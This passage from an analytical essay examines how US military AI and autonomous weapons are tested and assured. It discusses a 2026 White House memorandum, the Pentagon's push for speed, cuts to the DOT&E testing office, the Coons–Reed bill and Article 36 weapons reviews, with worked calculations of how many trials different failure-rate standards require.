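The memorandum tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also to ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. The definition includes no probability or number of uses, so it does not distinguish a weapon that fails once in 100 uses from one that fails once in a million. Robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions. Testers can try some of those conditions, but they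 have no operational profile from which to draw a random sample.

The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This should keep test results valid for longer, because a supplier could not quietly replace the tested version. The memorandum also called for standard test methods within 120 days and for an AI test range, if money is available.

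The memorandum assigns the writing of test methods to the director of national intelligence and to the defense secretary, acting through the head of the National Security Agency. It does not specify who will carry out the tests. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum neither names an office responsible for assurance nor directs any funding to it. That is a little too strong, because writing test methods is part of assurance.

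A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, warning that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths and asking how the Pentagon would prevent them (Gallego, 2026). He also warned that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after an accident there, which gives an enemy a motive to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. Random trials would not measure the risk of an enemy deliberately causing an accident.

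### The case for speed

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 called for adopting the most advanced AI models within 30 days of their release and left the method to later guidance, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that come from the Pentagon's own rules rather than from law. The board therefore cannot waive the operational tests that Title 10 requires of major programmes, but it might be able to waive the tests in Directive 3000.09, which is a Pentagon rule.

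The White House argues that earlier administrations slowed adoption with undue bureaucracy while competitors kept fielding AI and autonomous weapons. In September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the military's use of drones. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the command as a response to a purchasing system that cannot keep pace with technology. An internal memo sets October 1, 2027 as the date for the command's initial capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

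Delays in fielding can kill people. The Army had corrected Patriot's clock error nine days before the Scud hit the barracks at Dhahran, but the new software arrived the day after the attack. Drone defence now faces a similar problem, because attackers can change their drones faster than the Pentagon approves new weapons to stop them. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to shorten those approvals.

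Whether a test is worth the delay depends on how long it takes and what it is likely to find. Suppose ten drones attack a base every month. The old defence stops five, and a new one should stop eight. But there is a one-in-five chance that the new one has a flaw and will stop only two, that engineers will need six months to fix it, and that crews will keep using it in the meantime. Fielding it at once changes the number of drones that get through in six months by an average of

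0.8 × 18 − 0.2 × 18 = 10.8 fewer.

If a one-month test would reveal the flaw, the base could keep the old defence until it had the result. It would then get five months of benefit if the new defence is sound and lose nothing if it is flawed, for an average of 0.8 × 15 = 12 fewer deaths. A two-month test would reduce that average to 9.6, which is worse than not testing. A slow test can therefore lead to more deaths than it prevents, as supporters of speed argue, but a quick test can be better than none. Counting the friendly aircraft that a flawed defence might shoot down, which this calculation omits, would justify a longer test.

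The new command's emphasis on cheap drones could make good testing easier, because a programme with the budget for thousands of drones can afford to use up a few hundred in trials. At $2,000 each, 299 drones cost about $600,000, less than a single JASSM cruise missile.

Kane and Chaudhry agree with supporters that many of the old barriers should have been removed long ago. Even so, the department missed its own July deadline for initial demonstrations of its priority AI projects and by August had not commented on their status. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that evaluating models too little can defeat the purpose of adopting them quickly, because operators who do not know how a model fails will learn not to trust it and work around it.

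### Fewer people to check the evidence

In May 2025 Hegseth roughly halved DOT&E, the office best placed to judge these weapons, to 46 people, saying it had been doing redundant work. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The directive relies on DOT&E to set standards for realistic tests, approve test plans for major programmes and decide which data to collect after fielding. A smaller office can still do this for some weapons, but the number of autonomous weapons is growing.

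GAO found similar gaps in the office that oversees responsible use of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials said that other priorities, such as guidance on generative AI, had interfered.

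These figures show weak oversight, but not that any particular weapon went untested. The armed services run most tests themselves, and some of the 29 unfinished efforts may matter little. More directly relevant evidence comes from officials, who acknowledged that weapons and other AI projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

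### The Coons–Reed bill

In June 2026 two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, proposed turning much of the directive into law, which would put it beyond the Barrier Removal Board's authority. Their *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* would require reviews before prototyping and before fielding. DOT&E would have to ensure that each covered system, including those it does not currently oversee, works as anticipated in realistic conditions. The bill specifies no failure rate, and its testing language closely follows the directive's.

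Under the bill, an approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". A company that replaces its language model every three months would release 12 versions in that time. If a new version counts as substantially similar, the evidence could be nearly three years out of date. If it does not, officials would have to conduct 12 reviews. The bill would work better if it specified how testers should measure similarity, for example by running both versions on the same situations and counting the differences.

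The bill is looser than the directive in one respect. Its testing requirements apply only to systems covered by its general policy, and it exempts supervised weapons that defend against sudden or massed attacks from that policy. Read literally, the bill would not require the tests for a weapon like Patriot, whereas the directive exempts such weapons only from the senior review. Other laws and rules on testing would still apply to these weapons.

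The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the bill into its draft of the annual defence act, according to Liang. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository might be the most valuable part of the draft, because near misses are far more common than disasters. If it also recorded each weapon's hours or missions, analysts could calculate failure rates, which accident reports don't include. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more decisions to the Pentagon. In the summer, Liang judged it uncertain whether the Senate provisions would become law.

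### Weapons reviews under international law

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires governments to review each new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review before development and another before fielding.

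A reviewer has to decide whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a specific military target. A few shots at a range can settle this for a rifle, but the answer for a weapon with a learned component depends on where soldiers use it. Suppose a drone mistakes one bus in 1,000 for a missile launcher. In a desert where it sees two buses a day, it will attack one about every 500 days. In a city where it sees 2,000 a day, it will attack about two a day. A reviewer who has separate test results for each environment could approve the drone for the desert alone.

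Article 36 does not specify how many trials a review needs or what error rate is too high. Governments conduct their own reviews and do not have to publish them, so one country may approve a weapon on evidence that another would reject.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, recommended stricter rules in 2021. It urged governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people. It would allow others only under effective human supervision and with limits on what they target, where they are used, and how long and how widely they operate.

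The scope of the first ban depends on what "sufficiently" means. The decoy program that launches correctly in 9,990 of 10,000 realistic trials has predictable effects on average, but its engineers cannot explain the ten failures. Requiring an explanation of each failure would rule out almost every large learned component, but testers can meet the requirement if a measured failure rate for each environment is enough. The ICRC's other limits make testing easier. A weapon that operates for one hour over an empty stretch of sea will meet far fewer kinds of situation than one that operates in a city for a week, so a few hundred trials can cover much more of its operational profile.

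A growing number of governments and campaign groups want autonomous weapons regulated or banned, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a text.

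Any agreement would also need evidence that governments were obeying it. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for an operator's approval before attacking, and a software update can remove that requirement after they leave. Tamper-proof records of each decision to attack could help. The US Senate committee's text would require weapons to record how they select targets, but governments may be unwilling to show such records to foreign inspectors.

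### A fixed failure rate or better than soldiers

Lin and colleagues rejected the idea that a military robot must be infallible. They adopted the standard of the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued in 2007 that the practical goal is to build robots that perform better than human soldiers, particularly by committing fewer war crimes. This standard seemed low to them because soldiers break the laws of war often enough, and robots have no fear or anger to make them overreact.

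The standard may be low, but showing that a machine meets it takes more evidence than a fixed limit does. Suppose the limit is one wrongful attack in 100 decisions, and the machine's true rate is one in 200. Testers want at most a 5 percent chance of passing a machine that is no better than the limit, and an 80 percent chance of passing this one. They need about 2,000 trials. (A plan of 299 trials with no failures allowed would be cheaper, but this machine would pass it only 22 percent of the time.)

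Now suppose the machine has to beat soldiers, whose true rate is also one in 100. Testers don't know that rate in advance, so they have to measure it too. With the same chances of error, they need about 3,700 trials of the machine and 3,700 of soldiers.

The soldiers' trials are also harder to make realistic. Soldiers in an exercise know that nobody is trying to kill them and that observers are watching, so they are unlikely to commit the crimes of fear and revenge that Arkin's argument is about. Wartime records do not solve this, because soldiers rarely report their own crimes and nobody counts the decisions in which they behaved lawfully. Exercises are much better at measuring honest mistakes, such as confusing a farmer's lorry with a military one.

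An average can hide serious failures. Suppose soldiers make a wrongful attack in 1 percent of decisions everywhere, while a machine does so in 0.2 percent of decisions in open country and 3 percent in towns. If 90 percent of decisions are in open country, the machine's overall rate is

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.48 percent.

The weapon performs better than the soldiers overall but is three times as dangerous to people in towns. The comparison should also account for scale, because a machine with half the soldiers' error rate that makes ten times as many decisions will make five times as many mistakes.

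A fixed limit on the rate of wrongful attacks can be applied without measuring the soldiers' rate, but it can keep a worse option in use. If the limit is 1 percent, the machine's rate is 2 percent and the soldiers' is 5 percent, rejecting the machine leaves the soldiers making more than twice as many wrongful attacks as it would. Requiring only that the machine do better than soldiers could allow one with a 4 percent rate, which might be intolerable if the army could wait or use neither. It is reasonable to apply both tests, with a fixed limit for attacks on civilians and friendly forces and a comparison with whatever the machine would replace.

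The Coons–Reed bill includes a comparison that is easier to measure. It would exempt a weapon without continuous human monitoring from its general rules if the defense secretary found the weapon "safer and more reliable" for its intended use than approved alternatives with continuous supervision. Congressional defense committees would then have 30 days to object. Testers could present the supervised and unsupervised weapons with the same staged attacks, friendly aircraft and civilian vehicles, and count each weapon's mistakes. The tests would have to include real operators working at combat speed, because a supervisor with plenty of time to think would make the supervised weapon look safer than it is.
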